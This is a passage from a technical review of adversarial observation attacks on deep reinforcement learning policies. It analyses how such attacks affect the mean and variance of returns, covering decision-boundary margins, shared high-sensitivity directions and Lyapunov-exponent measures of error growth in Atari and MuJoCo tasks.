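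Across the 13 Atari policies, seven trained with DQN and six with A2C, PA-AD lowered the average return more than any other attack. It left the standard deviation below the clean value for nine of them, above it for two and unchanged for two. At least one of the weaker attacks, however, raised the standard deviation by 40% or more for nine of the 13. (All but one of the budgets were smaller than a single brightness step, so most of these perturbations would not survive 8-bit storage.)

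A stronger attack doesn't always reduce the variance. In Ant, the standard policy's return fell from −872 ± 436 under the learned adversary to −2,580 ± 872 under PA-AD, and its standard deviation under PA-AD was higher than without any attack. This is probably because Ant has no fixed score for failure, unlike Pong, where a player can't do worse than −21. A robot that walks backwards loses more points the faster and longer it walks, so even an attack that always succeeds can produce very different returns.

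The standard Hopper policy's return also varied more under the stronger attack, going from 636 ± 9 to 160 ± 136. The policy failed under both attacks, so the added variance probably came from differences among the failures, such as falls after different numbers of steps. A third exception, a HalfCheetah policy trained against a learned attacker, fits the model better. PA-AD cut its return from 5,058 ± 718 to 2,576 ± 1,548, as would be expected if an attack that had mostly failed now succeeded about half the time.

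### How well the model fits

The published averages allow a rough check of the model. The table uses a policy's clean mean for H and its lowest mean under any attack by Zhang, Sun and their colleagues for L. It compares the measured standard deviation with the model's value, √((H − μ)(μ − L)), where μ is the attacked mean.

| Policy and attack | Mean | H | L | Model | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
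| Robust Hopper, learned adversary | 1,076 | 3,705 | 856 | 760 | 791 |
| RoadRunner DQN, critic attack | 5,765 | 46,278 | 0 | 15,283 | 12,331 |
| Robust walker, learned adversary | 2,908 | 4,487 | 1,042 | 1,717 | 1,136 |
| Standard HalfCheetah, random noise | 5,486 | 7,117 | −660 | 3,166 | 1,378 |
| Pong DQN, attack on the preferred move | −10 | 21 | −21 | 18.5 | 4 |
| Robust HalfCheetah, learned adversary | 3,028 | 3,632 | 2,512 | 558 | 23 |

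The model fits the robust Hopper very well. Its figures match what we would expect if about 46 of the 50 episodes ended in an early fall and the other four went as well as episodes do without an attack. The measured value can slightly exceed the model's because H and L are averages rather than extremes. The fit for RoadRunner is fairly close. Only the individual returns could show whether there were two outcomes.

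The walker's measured spread is about two thirds of the model's. A walker can fall after 200 steps or after 800, so its returns also fill the range between the extremes. HalfCheetah episodes always run to full length, and an attack can slow the runner by different amounts.

The model fails badly in the last two cases because it allows only complete success or complete failure, and attacks like these consistently do partial damage. The attacked DQN lost most of its Pong games by a similar margin, and the learned adversary took about a sixth of the robust HalfCheetah's return in practically every episode. The variance depends on how unevenly the damage falls across episodes, and a moderate drop in the mean can come from even or uneven damage.

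### Dividing by the mean

Researchers often compare the spread of quantities of different sizes by dividing the standard deviation by the mean. This works badly for attacked returns, as the standard HalfCheetah policy shows:

| Attack | Return | Standard deviation ÷ mean | Standard deviation ÷ clean mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,117 ± 98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Random noise | 5,486 ± 1,378 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
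| RS | 489 ± 758 | 1.55 | 0.11 |
| Learned adversary | −660 ± 219 | −0.33 | 0.03 |

The standard deviation of returns under RS is only a little over half that under random noise, but the coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) is six times as large because the mean fell close to zero. Under the learned adversary, the mean is negative, so the coefficient is also negative and meaningless as a measure of spread.

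The ratio also depends on where the reward scale has its zero, which is arbitrary. Adding 1 point to the reward at every step of HalfCheetah would raise each return by 1,000 points, since every episode lasts 1,000 steps. This would not change which behavior is best, but the ratio under RS would drop from 1.55 to 0.51.

Dividing by the clean mean instead, much as WMAttack does in its variability score, keeps the denominator the same for every attack on a policy, so the last column rises and falls with the standard deviation. This works only if the clean return is well above zero.

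### Newer benchmarks

Two recent benchmarks could have tested the pattern on a larger scale. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) tested DQN, PPO and SAC policies on a simulated moon landing and a highway-driving task. It combined three gradient attacks and an unattacked baseline with various defences that alter the observation before the policy receives it. This made 192 combinations, each run for 600 episodes over five budgets from 0 to 0.05.

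Their main result for each combination is the area under the curve of return against budget, divided by the clean baseline. A score of 1 means no loss. Without a defence, the SAC lander scored 0.59 under PGD and 0.97 under FGSM, while the PPO driver scored 1.000 under every attack. The PPO lander scored as low as −16.7 with one defence. Mohan and colleagues note that this policy was barely better than a random one, so a small denominator may have inflated the figure.

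These scores can't show whether variance rose or fell, because they include no standard deviations and average over the budgets at which the spread might first grow and then collapse. The 120 episodes at each budget would be enough to calculate the variance, and the RoAd-RL software already includes CVaR among its measures.

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers more than 60 tasks in which noise or an attacker can disturb the observations, rewards, actions or environment. As random noise in the observations of a PPO policy on HalfCheetah increased, the average return fell, and it fell fastest when the policy had been trained without noise. On Ant, false observations chosen by a large language model reduced performance more than uniform noise did. The paper mainly reports curves of average reward, so its results support the claim that disturbances lower returns but do not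 establish how they affect variance.

Gu and colleagues varied how often the attacker intervened and found that attacks every 100 steps lowered the return more than attacks every 500 steps. This experiment could easily be adapted to increase the frequency gradually, from no attacks to an attack at every step, and record the standard deviation at each setting to see whether it rises and then falls. This would be a cleaner test than comparing six different attacks, which differ in much more than their success rate.

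### The claim that survives

On current evidence, an attack that ruins some episodes and spares others usually raises the variance of returns. If the attack ruins every episode and failure has a roughly fixed score, the variance falls sharply, often to below its value without an attack. The evidence for this drop is strong on Atari, with 1,000 episodes per result, and weaker on MuJoCo, where most of it comes from a few policies and 50 episodes at a time.

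Whether an attack ruins some episodes or all of them depends on the attacker as well as the policy, so a high standard deviation may only mean that the tester hasn't found the strongest attack. The robust Hopper policy had occasional good episodes under the learned adversary, which looked like partial resistance, but PA-AD eliminated them. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) used 2,328 learned attackers per policy, while most earlier work used 30 to 200. They found that the training settings that produce the strongest attacker for one policy often produce a weak one for another, which makes testing with only a few attackers even riskier.

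A low standard deviation can be just as misleading. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic* includes a robustly trained PPO walker that scored 4,323 ± 6 without an attack and 4,101 ± 19 under an adversary trained with PPO. Under an adversary trained with SAC on the same budget, the walker scored 293 ± 900.

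## Decision boundaries and directions of high sensitivity

Whether an attack ruins some episodes or all of them depends partly on how close the policy's observations lie to a decision boundary. For a policy that picks the action with the highest score, such as a DQN, the boundary lies where the two highest scores are equal. The margin of an observation is its distance to the nearest point on that boundary. A perturbation shorter than the margin can't change the action, and one slightly longer can change it only if it points almost directly at a nearest part of the boundary.

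### A two-action example

Suppose that a game has two moves, left and right, and that the observation consists of two numbers, x and y. The policy scores the moves as follows:

score(left) = 4x + y

score(right) = x + 5y

At the observation (3, 2), left scores 14 and right scores 13, so the policy moves left with a score gap of 1. The weight vectors are (4, 1) and (1, 5). Their difference is (3, −4), which has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so a step of length 1 straight towards the boundary would reduce the gap by 5. Therefore

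margin = score gap ÷ length of the difference of the weight vectors = 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2

The table compares two shifts of length 0.25. One points straight at the boundary, and the other came from a random draw.

| Shift | New observation | Left | Right | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 2) | 14 | 13 | left |
| Towards the boundary (−0.15, +0.20) | (2.85, 2.20) | 13.60 | 13.85 | right |
| Random (+0.20, +0.15) | (3.20, 2.15) | 14.95 | 13.95 | left |

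This random shift happens to run parallel to the boundary, so the gap stays at 1. With two inputs, about one in five random shifts of this length would change the move. An Atari policy has 28,224 inputs, and with that many, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given one. Typically, only 1/√28,224, or 1/168, of a random shift's length lies along the direction straight towards the boundary. If the boundary is roughly flat, a random shift 25% longer than the margin therefore typically covers less than 1% of the distance to it.

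A large score gap doesn't guarantee a large margin. Multiplying every weight in the example by ten would make the gap ten times as large but leave the margin at 0.2. The margin also depends on how we measure distance. In most of the attacks described so far, the attacker may change each input by up to ε. The gap can then fall by at most (3 + 4)ε = 7ε, so the move can change once ε exceeds 1/7, or about 0.14.

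### Finding the boundary of a neural network

A neural network's boundary is curved, so its margins have no such simple formula. Close to an observation, however, the network is approximately linear, and the margin is roughly the score gap divided by the length of the gap's gradient. With more than two actions, the nearest boundary is the one with the alternative action that has the smallest ratio. The DeepFool attack moves the observation to the nearest boundary of the linear approximation, recalculates the approximation there, and repeats.

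The Carlini-Wagner attack instead searches for an altered observation ŝ that minimises

c · J(ŝ) + ‖ŝ − s‖²

J is a loss that favours a change of action, ‖ŝ − s‖ is the length of the perturbation, and c sets the balance between them. The elastic-net attack adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute changes, which concentrates the perturbation on fewer pixels. Any of these searches may miss a closer boundary point, so the distance each one finds is an upper bound on the margin.

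Other methods fix the size of the perturbation and look for the most effective direction. Korkmaz (2020) proposed one such method in *Nesterov Momentum Adversarial Perturbations in the Deep Reinforcement Learning Domain*. Each step combines the direction of earlier steps with a new gradient, which the attacker calculates slightly ahead of the current observation, at the point where the accumulated motion would carry it.

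### Sensitivity measured by lost reward

A changed action isn't necessarily a harmful one. When the ball in Pong is far away, a single wrong move of the paddle may cost nothing. Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, therefore rejects a definition of sensitivity based on changed actions. An image classifier has a correct label for every picture, but reinforcement learning has no correct action to compare against, only the reward that the policy eventually collects. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the formal description of a task; here each game is one.)

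By her definition, v is a high-sensitivity direction if, for some small ε,

E[R with every observation shifted by εv] ≪ E[R without a shift]

E[R with every observation shifted by εr] ≈ E[R without a shift]

R is the return and r is a random direction of the same length as v. The definition sets no numerical threshold for "much less" or "about equal", so borderline cases require judgement. It also concerns only the expected return. A shift that makes one episode in 100 fail wouldn't qualify, because it lowers the mean by at most 1% if returns can't be negative, but it could greatly increase the standard deviation.

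Korkmaz proves that such directions exist for a policy with linear scores. Each action a has a weight vector w_a, and the policy takes the action with the highest score w_a · s. She assumes that the weight vectors have similar lengths and don't point in nearly the same direction. She also assumes a set of states where the best action earns a reward of 1, while another action b earns nothing in many of them. In all these states, the best action's score exceeds every other action's score by more than c and less than d.

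The high-sensitivity direction is then w_b, the weight vector of the bad action. Adding a multiple of w_b to the observation raises b's score by the same amount in every state. It raises the other scores less, because their weight vectors point in other directions. A large enough multiple closes even a gap of d, and the policy then takes action b in all these states. With many inputs, a random shift of the same length is nearly perpendicular to every weight vector, so it changes the scores too little to close a gap of c. Korkmaz considers it plausible that neural networks behave similarly, but doesn't prove it.

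The proposition explains how one fixed perturbation can work throughout an episode, but not why returns would become erratic. In her linear case, the perturbation succeeds in all the important states, so the policy would fail consistently rather than have a mix of good and bad episodes.

### One perturbation for a whole game

Korkmaz tested the idea on six Atari games, using policies trained with double DQN, a variant of DQN designed to reduce its tendency to overestimate values. She computed perturbations in three ways. In the first, the baseline, the attacker finds a new direction for every observation. In the second, the attacker computes one direction from a random state in one episode and applies it to every observation in another episode. In the third, the attacker also uses a single direction, but computes it from a different game.

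She set the length of the perturbation so that Gaussian noise of the same length had little effect, then measured the damage as

impact = (clean score − attacked score) ÷ (clean score − worst score)

The worst score is what the policy gets by choosing the worst action in every state, so an impact of 0 means no damage and 1 means complete failure. The table shows the results for the elastic-net attack, averaged over ten episodes, with the standard error after the ± sign.

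| Game | Gaussian noise | New direction for every observation | One direction from one state | One direction from another game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.078 ± 0.037 | 0.646 ± 0.018 | 0.764 ± 0.022 | 0.496 ± 0.055 |
| RoadRunner | 0.027 ± 0.025 | 0.821 ± 0.046 | 0.961 ± 0.008 | 0.816 ± 0.034 |
| JamesBond | 0.038 ± 0.063 | 0.098 ± 0.047 | 0.612 ± 0.040 | 0.910 ± 0.051 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.054 ± 0.025 | 0.750 ± 0.030 | 0.980 ± 0.002 | 0.993 ± 0.002 |
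| TimePilot | 0.031 ± 0.063 | 0.815 ± 0.049 | 0.517 ± 0.085 | 0.312 ± 0.118 |
| Pong | 0.045 ± 0.018 | 0.995 ± 0.003 | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 0.946 ± 0.017 |

In every game except TimePilot, one fixed direction did more damage than a new direction computed for each observation. The difference was largest in JamesBond, where the player must jump over obstacles. The fixed direction kept pushing the policy towards the same action, which stopped the player from jumping far enough. The individually computed directions led to different wrong actions in different states, which did little harm. In CrazyClimber, the fixed direction left the player stuck where almost any other action would have freed it.

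Korkmaz also measured how concentrated the action changes were on a single alternative. In CrazyClimber, 70.8% of the changes were to one action, compared with 38.0% in BankHeist, 34.5% in JamesBond and 18.5% in TimePilot. In RoadRunner, 27.9% were to the two actions that move the player directly left, whereas an even spread over all 18 actions would give about 11%. The bias is very strong in CrazyClimber and moderate in most of the other games.

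The Carlini-Wagner attack gave less consistent results. A single direction from one state had an impact of 0.956 in CrazyClimber, but only 0.118 in BankHeist and 0.019 in JamesBond. When the direction came from another game, the impact was no greater than that of noise in three of the six games, but above 0.9 in RoadRunner and Pong. The shortest route to a boundary in one state is often, but not always, a high-sensitivity direction.

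Korkmaz also took directions computed on ordinary policies and applied them to policies trained with the method of Zhang and colleagues, which penalises a policy for changing its action under small perturbations. Directions from the same game had impacts of 0.397 in RoadRunner, 0.758 in BankHeist and 1.000 in Pong, while the impact of noise stayed below 0.07. A direction from CrazyClimber had an impact of 0.546 in RoadRunner and 0.659 in Pong.

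These results show that the robust policies remained vulnerable, but not necessarily to the perturbations they were trained to withstand. Zhang and colleagues trained their Atari policies against changes of up to 1/255 per pixel. Changing all 28,224 inputs by that amount gives a perturbation of length 168/255, or about 0.66. A shorter perturbation can still fall outside the range covered in training if it changes a few pixels by more than 1/255 each.

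Korkmaz attributes the shared directions to "non-robust features", patterns in the games that help a policy choose actions but that tiny changes to the image can alter. *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a summary of the same work, adds that visual similarity between two games didn't predict how well a direction transferred between them. This makes it less likely that the directions just exploit similar-looking screens. However, the policies also had similar networks, which might develop similar weaknesses whatever the game. Korkmaz found almost the same impacts across four variants of double DQN on Pong, but testing this explanation would require networks that differ much more. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* later reported that high-sensitivity directions are abundant and that more natural changes to the image can also reveal them.

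### Spread in the same results

Two attacks, each applied in three ways to six games, give 36 results. The standard error was larger than under Gaussian noise in 14 of them and smaller in 22. Every result covers ten episodes, so comparing standard errors is equivalent to comparing standard deviations.

With so few episodes, chance alone can make two estimates of the same standard deviation differ by a factor of about two. Only 11 results differ from the noise figure by more than that, one higher and ten lower. Nine of the ten lower results occurred where the impact was above 0.95, which fits the earlier finding that variance collapses when an attack succeeds nearly every time.

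The largest standard errors all came from TimePilot, under attacks that did partial damage. For example, the elastic-net direction from another game had an impact of 0.312 ± 0.118, or a standard deviation of about 0.37. If every episode had an impact of either 0 or 1, the standard deviation would have been about 0.46. But TimePilot's results already varied a fair amount under noise, with a standard deviation of about 0.20.

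### Do the same directions recur?

The 2022 experiments measured how much damage a direction does. In *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Korkmaz measured which directions are unstable during an episode and whether the same ones recur. For each observation, she calculated the gradient g along which the policy's preferred action loses probability fastest. The main unstable direction of a set of observations is the unit vector z that maximises the average of (z · g)².

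To compare two runs, she took the main direction from one, calculated this average for it on the observations of the other, and divided it by the highest average that any direction could achieve there. A result of 1 means that the first run's direction is as good as the best one for the second. The table compares two unattacked runs of the same policy, and an unattacked run with one under the Carlini-Wagner attack.

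| Game | Two unattacked runs | Unattacked and attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0.992 | 0.950 |
| BankHeist | 0.836 | 0.284 |
| RoadRunner | 0.765 | 0.162 |
| Pong | 0.493 | 0.041 |

Without an attack, the main direction recurred closely in Freeway, fairly closely in BankHeist and RoadRunner, and much less closely in Pong. The Carlini-Wagner attack changed it substantially in every game except Freeway. Three other attacks, including DeepFool and the elastic-net attack, changed it substantially in Freeway too, lowering the measure to between 0.69 and 0.79. Attacks change the direction partly by altering the images and probably also by leading the policy into different states. The measure compares only the main directions, so even a value near 1 doesn't show that most of the policy's sensitivity lies along that direction. The rest could be spread over many others.

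Korkmaz also tracked the size of the gradient from state to state. In RoadRunner and Freeway, it varied much more for adversarially trained policies than for ordinary ones. Adversarially trained policies train on perturbed observations or with a penalty for changing their actions. The plotted gradients are standardised, so they are better evidence that the sensitivity of these policies is uneven than that it is higher overall. Variation between states also needn't make returns vary between episodes.

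Korkmaz wrote in 2022 that ordinary and adversarially trained policies share "the exact same high-sensitivity directions", but in the 2024 results their main unstable directions were concentrated on separate parts of the image. Both findings can be true if a policy has several sensitive directions, because a transferred perturbation can do damage without following the main one, but "exact same" is too strong. Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, had also found that the smallest effective perturbations consisted more of smooth, low-frequency patterns for adversarially trained policies than for ordinary ones.

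### From margins to variance

The geometry suggests an explanation for erratic returns, in four steps:

1. Margins differ between states, so a given perturbation changes the action in some states and not in others.
2. Episodes pass through different states, so some encounter more small margins than others.
3. Only some changes of action cost much reward.
4. Some episodes therefore include a costly change and fail, while others avoid one and score normally.

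Indirect evidence suggests that margins differ between states. The gradients measured in the 2024 work vary between states, but a margin also depends on the score gap, which could partly cancel that variation. The Atari results are also consistent with uneven margins, since perturbations of a fixed length often did only partial damage.

Different episodes pass through different states, at least where the game or the policy has a random element, and attacks add to the differences. In Pong, BankHeist and CrazyClimber, Korkmaz found that the perturbation also changed the actions the policy would have chosen from unaltered observations, which suggests that it was visiting different states.

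In JamesBond, varied wrong actions did little harm while repeated ones did a great deal, which is good evidence that only some changes of action matter. Attacks that perturb only selected time steps rely on this. Kos and Song pointed out in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* that an attack is easier to carry out if it needs fewer perturbations.

The last step is an inference, and it doesn't follow from the other three alone. Suppose that an episode contains K critical states, in each of which a wrong action ends the run, and that the perturbation changes the action in a critical state with probability q. If these events are independent, the episode fails with probability

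p = 1 − (1 − q)^K

The two-outcome model from the previous section then gives the standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), as a share of the difference between a good return and a failed one. With 20 critical states, the results are:

| Chance of a wrong action in each critical state (q) | Episodes that fail (p) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.14 |
| 1% | 18% | 0.39 |
| 3.4% | 50% | 0.50 |
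| 10% | 88% | 0.33 |
| 20% | 99% | 0.11 |

If the attacker always finds the shortest route to the boundary, q is the share of critical states whose margin is smaller than the perturbation. As the perturbation budget increases, q rises, and the spread in reward first grows and then shrinks. The spread peaks when only about one critical state in 30 is vulnerable, so a policy can have large margins almost everywhere and still earn highly variable rewards.

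Independence is a strong assumption. A fixed direction may change the action in many similar states, and a single wrong action can lead to states the policy would otherwise never have reached. If the vulnerable states are concentrated in a few episodes, fewer episodes will fail than the formula predicts for the same q.

The argument also requires that a few mistakes decide the outcome. If an attack has an independent 10% chance of causing a mistake at each of 1,000 steps, and each mistake reduces the reward by 5 points, the average loss is 500 points. The standard deviation is only about 47, because the number of mistakes is similar in every episode. This may be why the robust HalfCheetah policy lost about 600 points under the learned adversary with a standard deviation of 23.

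A direct test would record several hundred unattacked episodes of one Atari policy and estimate the margin in every state. The experimenter would then restart the policy from a sample of saved states, force it to take the nearest alternative action once, and let it finish without further interference. The average loss of reward would show which states are critical. The experimenter could use the margins and losses to predict the failure rate and standard deviation at each budget, then compare the predictions with new attacked episodes. As a control, the experimenter could force the same number of wrong actions at random moments. If this produced the same spread, the positions of the small margins would not be an important cause of the variance.

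### Sensitivity without a boundary

For a policy with continuous actions, which has no decision boundary, the useful quantity is the local rate at which the action changes with the observation. For a small perturbation δ,

π(o + δ) − π(o) ≈ Jδ

Here J is the Jacobian, a table of how fast each output changes with each input. For the walker, it has six rows for the torques and 17 columns for the observations. If one torque changes by 4 for every unit of change in the rescaled tilt reading, then falsifying that reading by 0.05 changes the torque by 0.2, a tenth of its full range. An attacker who alters all 17 readings can make their effects on that torque add up. The worst-case rate is the largest factor by which J can stretch a perturbation, and the direction of the perturbation it stretches most is useful to an attacker in much the same way as the direction of the shortest route to a decision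 boundary.

There is no equivalent of the margin within which the action is unaffected. The damage depends on whether the walker can recover from slightly wrong torques, and so on how these errors grow over an episode. A high rate isn't always harmful, since a walker about to fall must respond strongly to a change in its tilt.

The number of inputs also matters. With 17 inputs, a random shift typically has 1/√17, or about 24%, of its length along any given direction, compared with 0.6% for an Atari image. This may help explain why random noise cut the PPO walker's average return by a third, while in Korkmaz's Atari tests the impact of noise was below 0.08 in every game. It may also explain why the MAD attack, which searches for the largest change in the torques, did not clearly harm that walker more than noise did.

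## How a small change grows over an episode

An attack on observations changes the environment only through the policy's actions. If a false reading alters one of the walker's torques, the walker ends that step in a slightly different posture. The next observation and action then differ as well, even if the attacker does nothing more. The return depends on whether the policy corrects this difference or enlarges it.

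A simple equation covers both possibilities. Let e be the distance between the attacked and unattacked paths, a the factor by which this distance changes in one step, and b the extra distance that the attack adds at each step:

next e = a · e + b

With a = 0.9, the distance never exceeds 10b, however long the attack lasts. With a = 1.175, it passes 10,000b after 47 steps. Most of that growth comes from the earliest pushes, since a single push at the first step would reach the same distance only about 12 steps later than the continued attack does.

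### A limit on the lost value

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues proved a limit on how much expected return an attacker can take from a policy:

largest loss of value ≤ α · D, where α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R

R is the size of the largest reward, and D is the largest total variation distance that the attacker can cause, in any state, between the action probabilities with and without the attack. This distance is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

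With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, α is 2 × (1 + 9,900) = 19,802. The discounted return lies between −100 and 100, so no attack can lower it by more than 200. The limit, α × D, reaches 200 when D is about 0.01, so it is uninformative for larger D. For a policy that draws a torque from a normal distribution, D reaches 0.01 when the mean torque shifts by only 2.5% of the standard deviation. For a DQN, D is 1 if the attacker can change the action it chooses in even one state, which makes the limit about 100 times the largest possible loss.

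The constant is so large because the attacker can cause an error at any of the roughly 100 steps that matter at this discount factor, and each error can lower the reward over the next 100 or so steps.

Some tasks are that fragile. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 at each step until the first wrong action and −1 at every step afterwards. An attack with a 1% chance of causing a wrong action at each step would lower the expected return by about 99 points, half of what the theorem allows. A walker can often recover from a wrong torque, but the theorem doesn't account for recovery because the only information it uses about the task is the discount and the size of the rewards. Zhang and colleagues used the result mainly to justify penalising changes of action during training. The theorem limits the loss of expected return but doesn't directly limit the variance.

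### Lyapunov exponents

To find out whether errors die out or grow in a particular task, we need to measure how the policy and the simulated body behave together. The maximal Lyapunov exponent λ does this. It is the average exponential rate at which two nearly identical trajectories (sequences of states) move apart:

distance after t steps ≈ e^(λt) × initial distance

More precisely, λ is the limit of (1/t) · ln(distance after t steps ÷ initial distance) as the initial distance shrinks to zero and t grows. If λ is negative, the trajectories converge. If it is positive, they separate exponentially until the distance is no longer small.

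Researchers run a simulation from two starting states a tiny distance apart, such as 0.0001. If the distance grows to 0.0005 in ten steps, the growth rate over those steps is ln(5)/10, or about 0.161 per step. They then shrink the distance back to 0.0001 without changing its direction and run another ten steps. They repeat this throughout the episode and average the rates. Without the shrinking, the distance would soon reach its maximum and stop growing.

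A system has one Lyapunov exponent for each dimension of its state. To estimate them all, researchers track one small perturbation per dimension and regularly make the perturbations perpendicular again, since otherwise they would all turn towards the direction of fastest growth. The sum of the exponents is the rate at which a small volume of starting states expands or contracts. A positive maximal exponent with a negative sum is typical of chaos, in which neighbouring trajectories separate but stay within a bounded region.

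### Measurements on trained policies

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, estimated these exponents for policies trained with SAC, TD3 (a refinement of DDPG) and the world-model agent Dreamer V3. They trained 63 policies, three per algorithm on each of seven tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. They ran each policy for 1,000 steps from each of 20 initial states, rescaling the perturbations every ten steps. Unlike the MuJoCo walker described earlier, the suite's walker earns at most 1 point per step, and its episodes always last 1,000 steps.

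With no actions, the maximal exponent was zero in every task. On the three simplest tasks, which involve moving a point to a target and balancing or swinging up a pole on a cart, SAC and TD3 gave negative exponents and Dreamer V3 gave small positive ones. On the three walker tasks and the cheetah task, the maximal exponent was positive and the sum of the exponents was negative for all three algorithms.

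The table below gives Young and Pugeault's averages for Dreamer V3. The last column is calculated from the exponent, assuming growth continues at the same rate.

| Task | Average reward (out of 1,000) | Exponent per step | Steps for an error of 0.0001 to reach 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointmass | 870 | 0.0326 | 283 |
| Cartpole Balance | 979 | 0.0249 | 370 |
| Cartpole Swingup | 781 | 0.0149 | 618 |
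| Walker Stand | 973 | 0.1688 | 55 |
| Walker Walk | 949 | 0.1614 | 57 |
| Walker Run | 646 | 0.1345 | 68 |
| Cheetah Run | 738 | 0.0337 | 273 |

In Walker Walk, an error of 0.0001 would reach size 1 in 57 steps, less than 6% of an episode. A tenfold more accurate sensor would delay this by only 14 steps. These times are approximate because the state mixes metres, radians and speeds, and growth usually slows before an error becomes that large. (An error of 1 radian in a joint is 57 degrees.)

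Young and Pugeault give an example of how such growth affects reward. They ran a SAC policy on Walker Walk from starting positions that differed only in torso angle, by up to 0.0005 degrees in either direction. Both the policy and the simulator were deterministic. The runs separated clearly after about 50 steps, and their total rewards differed considerably. At the rate measured for Dreamer V3, 0.0005 degrees would grow to about 1.6 degrees in 50 steps, so the two results are broadly consistent.

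Young and Pugeault also calculated an exponent for the sequence of rewards. It was positive on the walker and cheetah tasks and negative on the three simplest tasks, for all three algorithms.

Young and Pugeault conclude from the comparison with no action that neural-network controllers influence the stability of these systems. This is true, but the comparison is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a walker that applies no torque collapses and lies on the ground. Walking may amplify small errors regardless of what produces the torques. A hand-designed controller that walked at the same speed would make a better comparison.

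These experiments also changed the true state once, at the start, whereas an observation attack directly changes only what the policy observes and can do so at every step. The exponent still matters for such an attack, because a wrong action moves the true state off its path and the deviation then grows in the same way. But the exponent doesn't measure how much a false observation changes the action, which depends on the policy's local sensitivity.

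### When the return stops being smooth

If two trajectories separate only late in an episode, their discounted returns may differ little. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) works out how fast they must separate for the difference to matter. Its theorem assumes that states stay within a bounded region and that the dynamics, policy and reward have no sudden jumps.

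If λ is less than −ln γ, discounting outweighs the growth, and a small change δ in the starting state alters the return by at most a constant times δ. If λ is greater than −ln γ, the guarantee is much weaker:

change in return ≤ C · δᵖ, where p = −ln γ / λ

The exponent p follows from the time the trajectories take to separate. An initial difference δ grows to size 1 after about T = ln(1/δ)/λ steps. After that, the two trajectories' rewards may be unrelated, but discounting has reduced their weight to γᵀ, which equals δᵖ.

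At γ = 0.99, the threshold −ln γ is about 0.01 per step, and all seven Dreamer V3 exponents in the table exceed it. For Walker Walk, p is about 0.06, so making the initial error ten times smaller lowers the limit on the change in return by only 13%. Halving the limit requires an error more than 60,000 times smaller. About 56% of the total discounted weight comes after the 57 steps in the earlier calculation.

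The theorem gives an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that the return is jagged in any particular task. If every step paid the same reward, the return would be constant however quickly the trajectories separated. But Wang and colleagues give an example in which the return does change this abruptly. With specific numbers filled in, a state between −1 and 1 doubles at every step until it reaches −1 or 1, and the reward at each step is minus the absolute value of the state. A state that starts at exactly 0 never moves, so the return is 0. A state that starts at 0.0001 reaches 1 in 14 steps, and the return is about −88, where the lowest possible is −100.

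This example isn't chaotic, because the state comes to rest at one of the limits. A positive exponent can therefore come from a single unstable balance point, like a pencil standing on its tip. Chaos is more plausible for Young and Pugeault's walkers, because their exponents have a negative sum and they keep moving irregularly, but the maximal exponent alone wouldn't establish it.

Wang and colleagues also point out that the return is smooth if the episode has a fixed, finite length and the dynamics are differentiable. A smooth function can still be extremely steep, however. Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, prove a limit on the steepness for an episode of T steps:

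change in return per unit change of state ≤ K_R · [(γK)ᵀ − 1] / (γK − 1)

K is the largest factor by which one step can multiply a small difference between states, and K_R is the most the reward can change per unit change in state. With γ = 0.99, K = 1.175 and T = 100, the limit on the change in return is about 23 million times K_R per unit of initial error in the state. Because rewards are bounded, the actual change is far below this limit for all but the tiniest errors, so smoothness provides little practical protection over a long episode.

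### Changing the policy instead of the state

Related experiments change the weights of the policy network rather than the starting state. Wang and colleagues proved that the same exponent p applies to the expected return as a function of the weights. This matters for training because algorithms such as PPO estimate the slope of this function, and a jagged function may not have one.

One experiment tested this on randomly initialised networks for three tasks. It sampled slightly different weights around each network and measured how quickly the variance of the return shrank as the differences became smaller. For a smooth function, halving the differences should divide the variance by about four, giving a slope of 2 on a log-log plot. The slope was 1.98 for an inverted pendulum. For the acrobot, a chaotic two-link swinging arm, the estimate of p was 0.43 with γ = 0.9. The result for Hopper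 was also well below the smooth value. For both the acrobot and Hopper, the return became more jagged as γ approached 0.99. None of the networks had been trained, so the experiment doesn't show how jagged the return is around a competent policy.

In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) studied how a small change to a policy affects its return. They collected 600 policies at various stages of training with TD3, SAC and PPO. They made 1,000 copies of each policy, updated each copy once on different data, and ran it once from the same starting state. The simulator and the updated policies were deterministic, so any differences in return came from the update.

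Policies with similar average returns after an update differed widely in how much those returns varied. For some policies, up to about 10% of updates gave less than half the policy's most common return. Some Hopper policies with fast but unstable gaits had many such failures, while others with an upright gait and a similar return had few. *Moments Matter* (Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer, 2026) reports the same kind of test on PPO policies, with an average standard deviation of 799 points on Walker2D, 265 on HalfCheetah, 234 on Hopper and 106 on Ant.

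These are spreads between slightly different policies, so they can't stand in for the variance between episodes of one attacked policy. Both a change of weights and an attack shift the actions and can push a robot out of its gait, but an attacker chooses harmful changes, while a training update is meant to improve the policy. Rahn and colleagues suggest that a policy with a small spread after updates might also withstand other disturbances better, but they didn't test this with attacks on the policy's observations.

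### Falls and early termination

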